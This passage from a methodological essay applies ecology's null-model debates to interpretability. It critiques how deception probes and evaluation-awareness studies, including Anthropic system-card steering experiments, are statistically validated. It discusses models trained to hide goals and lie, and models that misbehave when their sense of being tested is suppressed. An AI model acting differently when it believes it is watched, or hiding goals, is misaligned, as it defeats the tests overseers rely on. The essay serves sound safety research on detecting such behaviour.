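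Khera measured the error rate on a synthetic task with known answers. With a limit of 5%, ten runs produced no false discoveries, and the test found features with large effects more often than those with small ones. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the test selected six of 89 candidates, while Gaussian knockoffs selected none. The standard correction for this kind of test requires a final stake of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, for each of the six. This high threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it could also cause the test to miss many features with modest effects.

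*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides similar guarantees for the average effects of patching and ablation, even when researchers choose new interventions in response to earlier results. These methods control errors from limited data and early stopping, but they don't check whether the null hypothesis suits the claim. For example, a latent that GPT-2 needs for almost any sentence could pass a removal test on the IOI task even if it has nothing to do with names. Guo and colleagues also point out that validating a latent by removing it doesn't test the effects of other interventions, such as steering.

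A benchmark with planted features also has to specify which claim it scores. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, separates recovering a feature's direction from showing that the feature affects the output. An SAE could succeed at one and fail at the other, so a single error rate for "finding features" would be ambiguous.

### A thousand candidate features

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 candidate features for a connection to deception, and 100 of them really have one. She can use a strict null model with a false-positive rate of 6% and power of 50%, or a loose one with a false-positive rate of 40% and power of 90%. The false-positive rates are similar to those of Gotelli's better and worse null models, and the power figures are hypothetical.

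| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 100 × 0.50 = 50 | 100 × 0.90 = 90 |
| False findings | 900 × 0.06 = 54 | 900 × 0.40 = 360 |
| Share of findings that are false | 52% | 80% |
| Real features missed | 50 | 10 |

Even with the strict null model, more than half the findings are false, because there are nine times as many irrelevant features as real ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were real, about 92% of the strict findings would be false. A false-positive rate is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a finding unless one also knows roughly how common real features are.

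To reduce the share of false findings to 10% while keeping 50% power, she would need a false-positive rate of 1/162, or about 0.6%. If she computes p-values by counting null cases, she would need at least 161 of them per feature. She would also need more data or a better statistic to keep the power at 50%, since a stricter threshold on the same data lowers it.

The loose null model finds 40 more real features but also 306 more false ones. If each finding needs a day of follow-up experiments, the extra findings take 346 days, or nearly nine for each additional real feature. That work might be worthwhile in an early search for signs of deception, where missing a feature could be dangerous and later experiments will remove the mistakes. The loose null model would be a poor choice for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever any selected feature is active.

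She could also use the loose test as a screen and apply the strict one to whatever passes. About 45 real features and 22 false ones would survive if the two tests made their errors independently, but false findings often have a common cause. For example, if both null models fail to preserve the tendency of deceptive prompts to be longer, a feature that tracks length can pass both tests, and more data will only lower its p-value.

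## Whether randomness deserves to be the default hypothesis

Connor and Simberloff offered ecologists a useful test, but they also held that anyone who attributes a pattern to competition must first reject the hypothesis of random colonization. This requirement gives chance a privilege that no other explanation has. Philosophers of biology have disputed that privilege, and their arguments only partly apply to neural networks.

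### The case for putting chance first

In 1979, Donald Strong, Lee Ann Szyska and Simberloff claimed "logical primacy over other hypotheses" for the hypothesis that a community's features are apparently random. Bausman (2018) explains in *Modeling* that, on their view, a good fit between an ecologist's hypothesis and the data is no evidence for that hypothesis until she has excluded the appropriate null hypothesis.

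One reason for this rule is parsimony, since a model without competition has one fewer cause. Another is that ecologists had come to find it too easy to explain patterns by competition. Zhang quotes a 1984 warning that competition was close to becoming a concept that could explain everything. If a researcher can find a mechanism to fit almost any pattern, it seems fair to put the burden of proof on her.

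Gotelli describes a case where using a null model corrected a mistaken inference. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than the mainland, and ecologists took this as a sign that closely related species compete. But a small random sample of species also has few species per genus. Suppose a mainland has 10 genera with 5 species each. An island with 10 of those 50 species chosen at random will have about 6.9 genera on average, or roughly 1.45 species per genus instead of 5. Simberloff allowed for this effect in 1970 and found that islands had slightly more species per genus than chance predicts, the opposite of what competition would produce.

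### Zhang's objections

Zhang agrees that ecologists needed better evidence for competition, but denies that they had to reject a null model first. Even if they can build a suitable one, Zhang argues, testing it would still differ in three ways from testing a null hypothesis in an experiment.

First, competition and random colonization don't cover all the possibilities. A drug either lowers blood pressure or it doesn't, but two bird species may occupy different islands for many other reasons. Rejecting random colonization therefore doesn't establish competition. An ecologist can replace "competition" with "anything except random colonization", but then she is no longer asking what produced the pattern.

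Second, nobody has controlled the other variables. Related species tend to disperse in similar ways, which makes them share islands more often than chance predicts, while competition makes them share islands less often. The two effects can cancel and leave a number of checkerboard pairs that looks random, so a non-significant result doesn't show that competition is absent.

Zhang overstates the difference between this and a controlled experiment by saying that a non-significant result in an experiment would justify rejecting the claimed effect. Bausman and Halina (2018) point out in *Not Null Enough* that experimenters commit a fallacy when they treat a failure to reject the null hypothesis as positive evidence of no effect.

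Zhang's third point is that there is only one real archipelago to compare with the many simulated ones, which Zhang likens to a drug trial with thirty patients in the control group and one in the treatment group. I find this the least convincing of the three. A p-value from counting null cases is valid with a single observation, and the test can have high power if the effect is large compared with the spread of the null cases. Ecologists can also combine archipelagoes, as Gotelli and McCabe did with 96 matrices.

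Zhang concludes that random colonization is best understood as a rival explanation, in which birds settle independently under certain constraints, not just a denial of competition, so it needs support like any other explanation. Its simplicity is not enough, because simplicity makes a hypothesis more likely only given further assumptions about the subject, and an ecologist who thinks birds rarely settle at random doesn't share those assumptions.

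Vellend (2014) reports a more radical argument by Clark and colleagues that randomness exists only in models, not in nature. On this view, every bird reached its island for some reason, and the ecologist calls the process random because she has left those reasons out. A good fit to a random model would then show how little she needs to know to reproduce the pattern, but wouldn't identify a cause.

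Zhang still sees a use for null models, which he illustrates with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of people live on a grid, and each person wants, say, at least a third of their neighbours to belong to their own group. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest suitable square. The neighbourhoods end up strongly segregated although nobody demanded segregation. A segregated map alone is therefore not evidence of extreme intolerance, though real segregation may arise differently. Similarly, a null model can show that a checkerboard alone is not evidence of competition.

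This leaves more of the burden of proof in place than Zhang's conclusion suggests. An ecologist who removes one species and watches the other move in can ignore the null model, but one whose only evidence is the pattern still has to show that the null model would be unlikely to produce it.

### Neutral theories and pseudo-nulls

Treating chance as the default hypothesis does the most harm when people come to believe it as a theory. Stephen Hubbell proposed neutral theory to explain why a few species in a forest are common and most are rare. Bausman pictures the forest as a board with a fixed number of squares and one tree on each. At every step, a random tree dies. With probability $1 - m$, the offspring of a random tree on the board replaces it, and with probability $m$, an immigrant from the surrounding region does. New species occasionally arise in that region. Every tree has the same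 chances, whatever its species.

*Null versus neutral models* (Gotelli and McGill, 2006) explains how a neutral model differs from a null model. Connor and Simberloff's null model keeps some differences between species and takes its constraints directly from the data. A neutral model removes all differences between species and needs rates of migration and speciation. Ecologists can rarely measure these rates, so they usually choose the ones that fit best, which biases the test towards keeping the neutral model. An estimate based partly on field data implied that the average tropical tree species would die out after nine generations.

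The two kinds of model also support different conclusions. Bausman distinguishes null modelling, which tests whether a process contributes to a kind of pattern at all, from baseline modelling, which measures how much each of several accepted processes contributes in one case. Physicists use baseline modelling when they calculate how a planet would move by inertia alone and attribute the deviation to gravity. They can reasonably do this because they have independent evidence for inertia. If a neutral model fits a pattern in a forest, the pattern is no longer good evidence of competition, but the fit doesn't establish that chance produced it.

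Hubbell nevertheless wrote in 2006 that a good fit "shifts the burden of proof" to anyone who wants a more complex theory. Bausman and Halina describe a counterexample by Purves and Pacala, in which two habitats are so different that no species can live in both, but trees within each habitat follow the neutral rules. The combined forest will fit neutral theory too, even though habitat strictly determines which species live where.

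Bausman and Halina call a hypothesis a pseudo-null if its supporters demand that others reject it first, and accept it as the best explanation if nobody does. Their other example is that chimpanzees prefer to steal food a competitor can't see. Most researchers think chimpanzees keep track of what others see. Critics propose that chimpanzees follow a rule about lines of gaze, and call this the null hypothesis because it is simpler. But the statistical null hypothesis in these experiments is that uncontrolled variation explains the results. The gaze rule is a second theory of chimpanzee cognition, and its supporters tend to choose a rule that fits the results after seeing them.

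When a probe separates lies from honest answers, a sceptic may say that it only detects surface features of the wording. That is often a good guess, but it is also a positive claim about the activations. If the sceptic names a new feature after every experiment, no experiment can count against her. She should name the feature in advance and predict how the probe will behave when the researcher varies that feature.

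### Weak nulls in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the opposite problem of choosing null hypotheses that are too easy to reject. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* illustrates this with an invented property called cosmicity, which is how closely a complex system resembles the universe. Brains and the universe both contain billions of interacting elements arranged in space. A brain will therefore have more cosmicity than a null model that omits the known structure of neural circuits, and a researcher could report this as a discovery. The paper estimates that similar reasoning affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies in a decade.

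It recommends testing new ideas against a benchmark model instead. The researcher generates data that match everything already known to matter and are otherwise as random as possible, then checks whether the new property is still unusual compared with those data. For a deception probe, she could match honest and deceptive prompts for topic, length, sentiment and the answer the task calls for.

Matching for sentiment would cause a Narcissus effect, however, if the model represents lying partly through something like negative sentiment.

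### Controls that an archipelago cannot offer

Much of Zhang's critique depends on ecologists being unable to rerun history without competition. Researchers can do something close to this with a network. Suppose a researcher makes ten copies of a model and trains five, chosen at random, to have a hidden goal and deny it. She gives the other five the same amount of training on something harmless. All ten then give the same denial, which is a lie only for the five with the hidden goal, and she records how strongly a deception probe responds to each.

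Ten copies can be split into five lying and five honest ones in 252 ways, so if every lying copy scores above every honest one, p is 1/252, or about 0.004. With three copies in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. Both groups here contain several real networks, and whether the training affected the probe is a yes-or-no question. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with one lying model and one honest one.

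Even with this control, the probe might respond to the hidden goal and not to the lie, so the researcher should also test it when the models admit the goal. Few people can afford to train a frontier model from scratch ten times, so in practice she can study only what further training can add, and a habit of lying added that way may work differently from one that arises unprompted. Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour, as Sutter and colleagues' two algorithms for one logic task did.

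### What a random network is good for

The critique applies even more strongly to networks in another respect. Some ecologists took random colonization seriously as an account of the islands, but nobody believes that a trained language model has random weights, so rejecting that hypothesis teaches us almost nothing about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself describes correcting such false findings as "a low bar".

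The case for random networks is stronger when they are used to test the method. A chemist runs pure water through an instrument to learn what it reads when the substance is absent, not because she suspects that her sample is water. In such a test, the informative result is a failure to reject the null. For example, Heap and colleagues found similar explanation scores for trained and randomized transformers, which counted against the scores, not against the trained models.

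Randomness therefore shouldn't be the default belief about a trained network. But a researcher who relies on a probe, an SAE or a circuit search still has to show what results it gives when the claimed effect is absent, and a random network is often an easy place to start.

### Rivals, effect sizes and usefulness

Comparing rival mechanisms is usually more informative than rejecting chance, provided that the rivals predict different results. Gotelli and McGill suggest testing neutral models against models based on differences between species. But even the best rival may predict poorly, so a simple baseline is still useful for exposing such cases. Suppose a probe flags 10 of 100 statements. The hypothesis that it detects lies correctly predicts its output for 80 of the 100, and the hypothesis that it detects long statements does so for 70. The first hypothesis wins, but predicting that the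 probe never flags anything would be right 90 times.

Effect sizes can settle questions that a significance test leaves open. Gotelli and McGill describe a study in which Werner Ulrich generated species matrices with a neutral model and tested them with an ordinary null model. Species sometimes occurred together significantly less often than the null model predicted, although the neutral model contains no competitive differences between them. But this effect was too weak to explain the patterns in real communities, because Ulrich's C-scores were only about 0.5 null standard deviations above the null mean, while those of 96 published matrices averaged more than 2.6.

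For a probe, the effect size also shows whether a significant result is large enough to matter. With about 6,800 independent test statements, half of them lies, an accuracy of 51% is significantly better than guessing at the 0.05 level, but no one could use such a probe as a lie detector. Reporting the effect only in standard deviations can also mislead, as the tiny but highly significant result for ResNet-34's modularity showed, so it is safer to report the raw difference as well.

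Some researchers would rather judge an explanation by its usefulness. For them, if a probe catches lies, it may not matter whether the model really represents lying. *Dead Salmons* presents this view favorably but warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null or estimate of uncertainty. A sensible comparison for a deception probe is an ordinary classifier that reads only the transcript. If the two catch the same lies with the same number of false alarms, the probe is useful, but using the model's internals has not improved detection. Both may then fail on a model that writes more convincing lies.

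*Dead Salmons* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. I think this is right, because requiring a comparison with hundreds of random networks for every hunch would discourage people from looking. The exemption has to end when a researcher claims a finding. She then needs fresh data, since she noticed the pattern because it stood out in the old data.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

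Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of Type I and Type II errors, did not think mathematics could decide which error is worse. They compared the choice to a court's in a 1933 passage that Bausman and Halina quote, saying that whether convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger to the community. Researchers today commonly accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative, whatever the consequences.

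In safety work, sometimes a false positive does more harm and sometimes a false negative does. Suppose a company is deciding whether to certify a lie detector, and relying on one that doesn't work would do 20 times as much harm as discarding one that does. It should certify the detector only if the probability that it works is above 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose instead that a probe suggests a model has a hidden goal, and ignoring a real warning would do 20 times as much harm as investigating a false one. The company should investigate if the probability that the warning is real is above 1/21, or about 5%.

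The usual error rates suit neither decision. Suppose the odds are even beforehand in both cases, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If the detector passes, the probability that it works is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

which is slightly too low to certify it. If the test of the warning is not significant, the probability that the warning is real is still

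$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

which is more than three times the level that justifies an investigation.

Both calculations assume that the null model suits the claim. If it doesn't, the real false-positive rate could be far above 5%.

Assuming chance until someone disproves it therefore has very different effects in the two cases. The burden of proof falls on people who want to rely on the detector in the first case, and on people who think the model may be dangerous in the second. A small or noisy experiment is then enough to dismiss the warning.

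## Choosing nulls for a claim that a model represents being tested

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing how it behaves. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Several groups have looked for evaluation awareness in models' activations.

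The statement that a model represents being tested combines four claims, and some can be true while others are false:

- A probe can tell test prompts from ordinary ones by their activations.
- Training created the representation that the probe reads.
- The representation concerns evaluation, not a topic or format that tests tend to share.
- The representation affects what the model does.

### Six models and two sources of prompts

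Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this representation in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same task but differ in, for example, whether they tell the model it is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each layer, they took the difference between the two final-token activations, averaged the 16 differences, and rescaled the average to length 1. A prompt's score is the component of its final-token activation along this direction.

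They tested the probe on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they believe false, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In every model, the probe's AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer. As a control, they tried ten random directions at each layer, which gave AUCs near 0.5. They concluded that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness and not a general property of the activations.

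The average is no evidence for this because, as in Raj's steering experiments, a random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the average will be near 0.5 whatever the activations are like. The spread around the average was small, so the control does rule out that almost any direction would separate these prompts. With ten directions, though, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

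The random-direction control would give much the same result if the probe detected only writing style and nothing about evaluation. Suppose the activations vary equally in 4,096 dimensions, and the two sources differ only in style, by five standard deviations along one axis. A probe on that axis separates them almost perfectly. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the axis, so the sources differ by only about 0.08 standard deviations along it, which gives an AUC of about 0.52 or 0.48.

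MASK and WildChat prompts differ in style. Many MASK prompts give the model a role and instructions, such as to act as a supermarket manager and blame a closure on the area's safety instead of on money. The WildChat prompts are ordinary requests, and Heidari and colleagues excluded any with a system message, where developers usually put such instructions.

Heidari and colleagues list differences in topic, style and length among their limitations, but argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect them because the two prompts in each training pair match on these features. This is an advantage over training a probe on the two datasets themselves. But the phrases "AI evaluator" and "real user" differ in more than whether they indicate evaluation. The same pairs could produce a direction for something like artificiality, which could also separate invented scenarios from real requests.

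One of their results suggests that the direction doesn't always represent evaluation. In Nemotron, the largest model, they also averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt. This gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, so MASK prompts tended to score as less test-like than WildChat prompts. They had set the decision rule using two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and it had the wrong sign for MASK. A representation of being tested should separate all three benchmarks from WildChat in the same direction.

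### Separating evaluation from format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately. Devbunova trained the usual kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from the opening messages of real conversations, matched for length. A language model then rewrote some of the real messages as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. When the rewriting only made the tone more academic, the probe classified almost none as evaluation, so it was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

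A second probe, trained on all four combinations of context and format, did much better. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as evaluation and recognized every conversational test prompt. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the underlying concept.

That conclusion is doubtful. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and one line of everyday dialogue contains little to mark it as a test. A perfect score therefore suggests that the probe learned to recognize the dataset. The probe could also have relied on signs of rewriting, since a language model had rewritten the ordinary messages in benchmark format but had not rewritten the real benchmark questions. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, which is hard to explain if it had learned the concept.

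Heidari and colleagues trained their probe differently, so the 94.5% figure does not apply to it. Running their probe on Devbunova's rewritten messages would show whether it has the same problem.

### A null for each claim

Each of the four claims has a different rival explanation, so each needs its own null model.

| Claim | Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys | What a pass would license |
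|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distinction is decodable | Labels shuffled among whole prompt sources, with the probe refitted each time | The activations, the grouping of prompts and the search for the best layer | The link between labels and activations | The activations carry something that varies with the labels |
| Training created the representation | The whole analysis repeated on networks with random weights | The architecture, prompts and labels | Everything learned | Training made the distinction easier to read |
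| It concerns evaluation | Labels swapped at random within pairs of prompts with the same topic, format and length | Topic, format and length | Which prompt in each pair is the test | The probe reads evaluation or something else that differs within the pairs |
| It affects behaviour | Steering along directions from neutral sentence pairs, with equal disruption | The fitting procedure, the tuning and the disruption | The evaluation content | This direction changes behaviour more than comparable ones do |

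The first null reassigns labels by whole source because all the prompts from a source share a label. With only MASK on one side and WildChat on the other, there are two ways to assign the labels, so the researcher needs more sources, not just more prompts, to get p below 0.5.

For the second claim, Heidari and colleagues compared checkpoints of the two Olmo models. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, already separated the prompts to some extent. The separation improved when developers trained the models on example responses and changed little after that. This is good evidence that later training strengthened the distinction instead of creating it. But a base model has already learned a lot, so the comparison can't show whether the distinction needs any training at all. A comparison with random networks could show this, but the paper doesn't include one.

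The third null depends on how well the pairs are matched. A researcher could build them by having the same language model rewrite both real test questions and real requests, so that both contain traces of rewriting. Even if the claim passed, a difference she had failed to match could still explain the result.

The paper's evidence on the fourth claim is mixed. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each response to a MASK prompt showed awareness of being tested. They checked whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted this rating. They used random directions well here, because they ignored the sign of the correlation and let the random directions search for their best layer too. The probe beat the best random result in only two of the six models, with correlations of 0.188 against 0.134 and 0.159 against 0.124. However, the test had little power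 because at least 93.9% of every model's responses were rated 0.

Steering had larger effects. Pushing the activations towards evaluation raised the average rating by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four steered models and had irregular effects in the fourth. These experiments have no random-direction control. Even with one, they would show mainly that a direction made from sentences about evaluators can make a model talk about evaluation. The safety concern is about a different outcome, that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

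### Choosing the nulls before seeing the results

A researcher who picks her nulls after seeing the data can keep those that her claim passes. The following procedure prevents this:

1. Write down each claim separately, along with the rival explanations that would produce the same result.
2. For each rival, choose a null model that contains the rival but not the claimed effect. Try it on a model with a planted distinction to see whether the test can detect one.
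3. Fix the test statistic, the rule for choosing a layer, the number of null cases, the threshold and the order of the tests.
4. Run the tests once, on data that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Report every test, including the failures.

Eftekharizadeh's study of explanations shows how to organize the data by dividing the questions into three sets: one for developing each method, one for settling choices such as the layer, and one for the final test. The study allowed a new method after a failure on the first set but not after a failure on the final test. It also describes the two methods abandoned during development.

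The order matters because testing claims in a fixed order can replace a correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the researcher tests the four claims in a fixed order, each at the 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. She can make a false claim only if she rejects the null for the first false claim on her list, which has a probability of at most 5%. However, she can't assert any claim that comes after a failed one.

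### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher collects prompts from ten sources: five benchmarks and five kinds of real use. Her probe has an AUC of 0.91 on sources it has not seen. She has fixed the four nulls in the order of the table above. The numbers are invented.

| Null model | Real result | Null results | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among sources | AUC 0.91 | Only the real labels and their exact reverse reach 0.91, out of 252 arrangements | 2/252 ≈ 0.008 | Pass |
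| Random weights | AUC 0.91 | Highest of 199 networks is 0.78 | 1/200 = 0.005 | Pass |
| Labels swapped within matched pairs | Probe ranks 110 of 200 pairs correctly | 100 expected, 113 needed for significance | 0.09 | Fail |
| Steering along neutral directions | Not run | – | – | – |

An AUC of 0.91 means the probe ranks 91% of random pairs correctly, but it ranks only 55% correctly when the two prompts have the same topic, format and length. The probe must therefore have relied mostly on topic, format or length.

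Low power is a poor explanation for this failure, because if the probe could really rank 60% of matched pairs correctly, the test would have detected it about 86% of the time. A weaker signal could still be there, or a different probe might find a stronger one, so we can conclude only that she has not established the third claim.

She can report that training made the difference between benchmark-like prompts and ordinary ones easier to read, but not that the model represents being tested. If she had chosen her nulls after seeing the results, she could have left out the third and published two p-values below 0.01. Steering would not establish the claim either, because a change in behaviour might come from pushing the model along a direction for benchmark format.

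### Random controls in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Three of Anthropic's cards from 2025 and 2026 use controls of the fourth kind. For each card, the researchers steered the model against directions related to evaluation and measured whether it behaved worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model an apparent chance to misbehave. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then inhibited ten SAE features and four directions derived from contrasting sentences. Inhibiting any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often, and inhibiting some of them also led to misbehaviour, in up to 8–9% of cases. Steering with ten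 random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour.

Random SAE features are a harder control than random directions in the whole space, because SAE features are directions along which the activations vary. The result is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the misbehaviour. For any single feature, ten controls can't give a p-value below 0.09, but comparing the two groups is more powerful. If five of the ten chosen features had caused misbehaviour and none of the ten random ones had, p would be about 0.016.

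The control has two other weaknesses. The four directions from contrasting sentences had different lengths, so the random features don't match them. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without degrading the model too much. If they looked at the evaluation directions while tuning, the random features did not get the same advantage.

Random features can't test the third claim. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting them would make the model behave worse for a reason unrelated to testing. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the sentences and the texts that activate the features don't mention good or bad conduct. That argument is reasonable, but a control would be better, such as inhibiting the same directions in situations the model takes to be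 real. If misbehaviour increased by the same amount there, evaluation awareness would not explain the increase.

The same card compares an early checkpoint from the later stages of training with the finished model, which bears on the second claim. Features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity rose most on the honeypots, but not on ordinary documents or chat questions. The ordinary texts are a useful control for a general rise in these features' activity. However, the lists of features that rose most also include ones for colons in data files and fragments of words. The researchers picked out the features that fitted the hypothesis, and a feature for fictional content need not represent being tested.

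The controls weakened the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's system card (2025) reports that inhibiting evaluation directions modestly increased misbehaviour in automated audits, in which another AI plays out many scenarios with the model. Random SAE features had similar but weaker effects, and the card attributes part of the increase to steering itself. In tests of deception and sycophancy, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the evaluation directions did. The card infers that evaluation awareness is unlikely to have a severe effect on those tests.

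The last step needs more support. If random features move the scores a lot, the test is noisy and could miss a real effect of the same size. A developer who wants reassurance should report the largest effect the data can't rule out, because the dangerous mistake here is missing a real effect (a Type II error).

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) comes closest to the null in the table. Its control directions came from neutral pairs, such as a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, and were fitted the same way as the evaluation directions. One of the four evaluation directions, which contrasts being tested with having a conversation, clearly increased misbehaviour in the audits. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. Because the researchers tried four directions, the best one should be held to a stricter threshold, and setting that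 threshold requires more than the "several" controls they used.

The neutral pairs could also be closer to the pair that produced the successful direction. That pair consists of two sentences about the Assistant, while the train sentences don't mention the Assistant. Pushing against any description of the Assistant's situation might affect its behavior, so a better control would contrast "The Assistant is an AI giving cooking advice via a spoken conversation with a user" with the plain sentence about having a conversation.

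Even a perfect control of this kind would not rule out the card's alternative explanation, that suspecting a test may be one of the ways the model recognizes misuse. If so, this suspicion would also help in real use, and inhibiting it would make the model behave worse without showing that the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

In another set of scenarios from the Opus 4.6 card, where the model could commit blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero under steering. That would be reassuring if steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers checked this with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 tokens per response and counted the model as aware in that response if any description mentioned being evaluated. By this measure, awareness fell but remained fairly common, so the model may have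 behaved well because it still recognized the test.

The oracle also needs a null, and running it on ordinary conversations would show how often it wrongly mentions evaluation. If it did so for 2% of tokens, independently, it would count $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of responses as aware even if none were.
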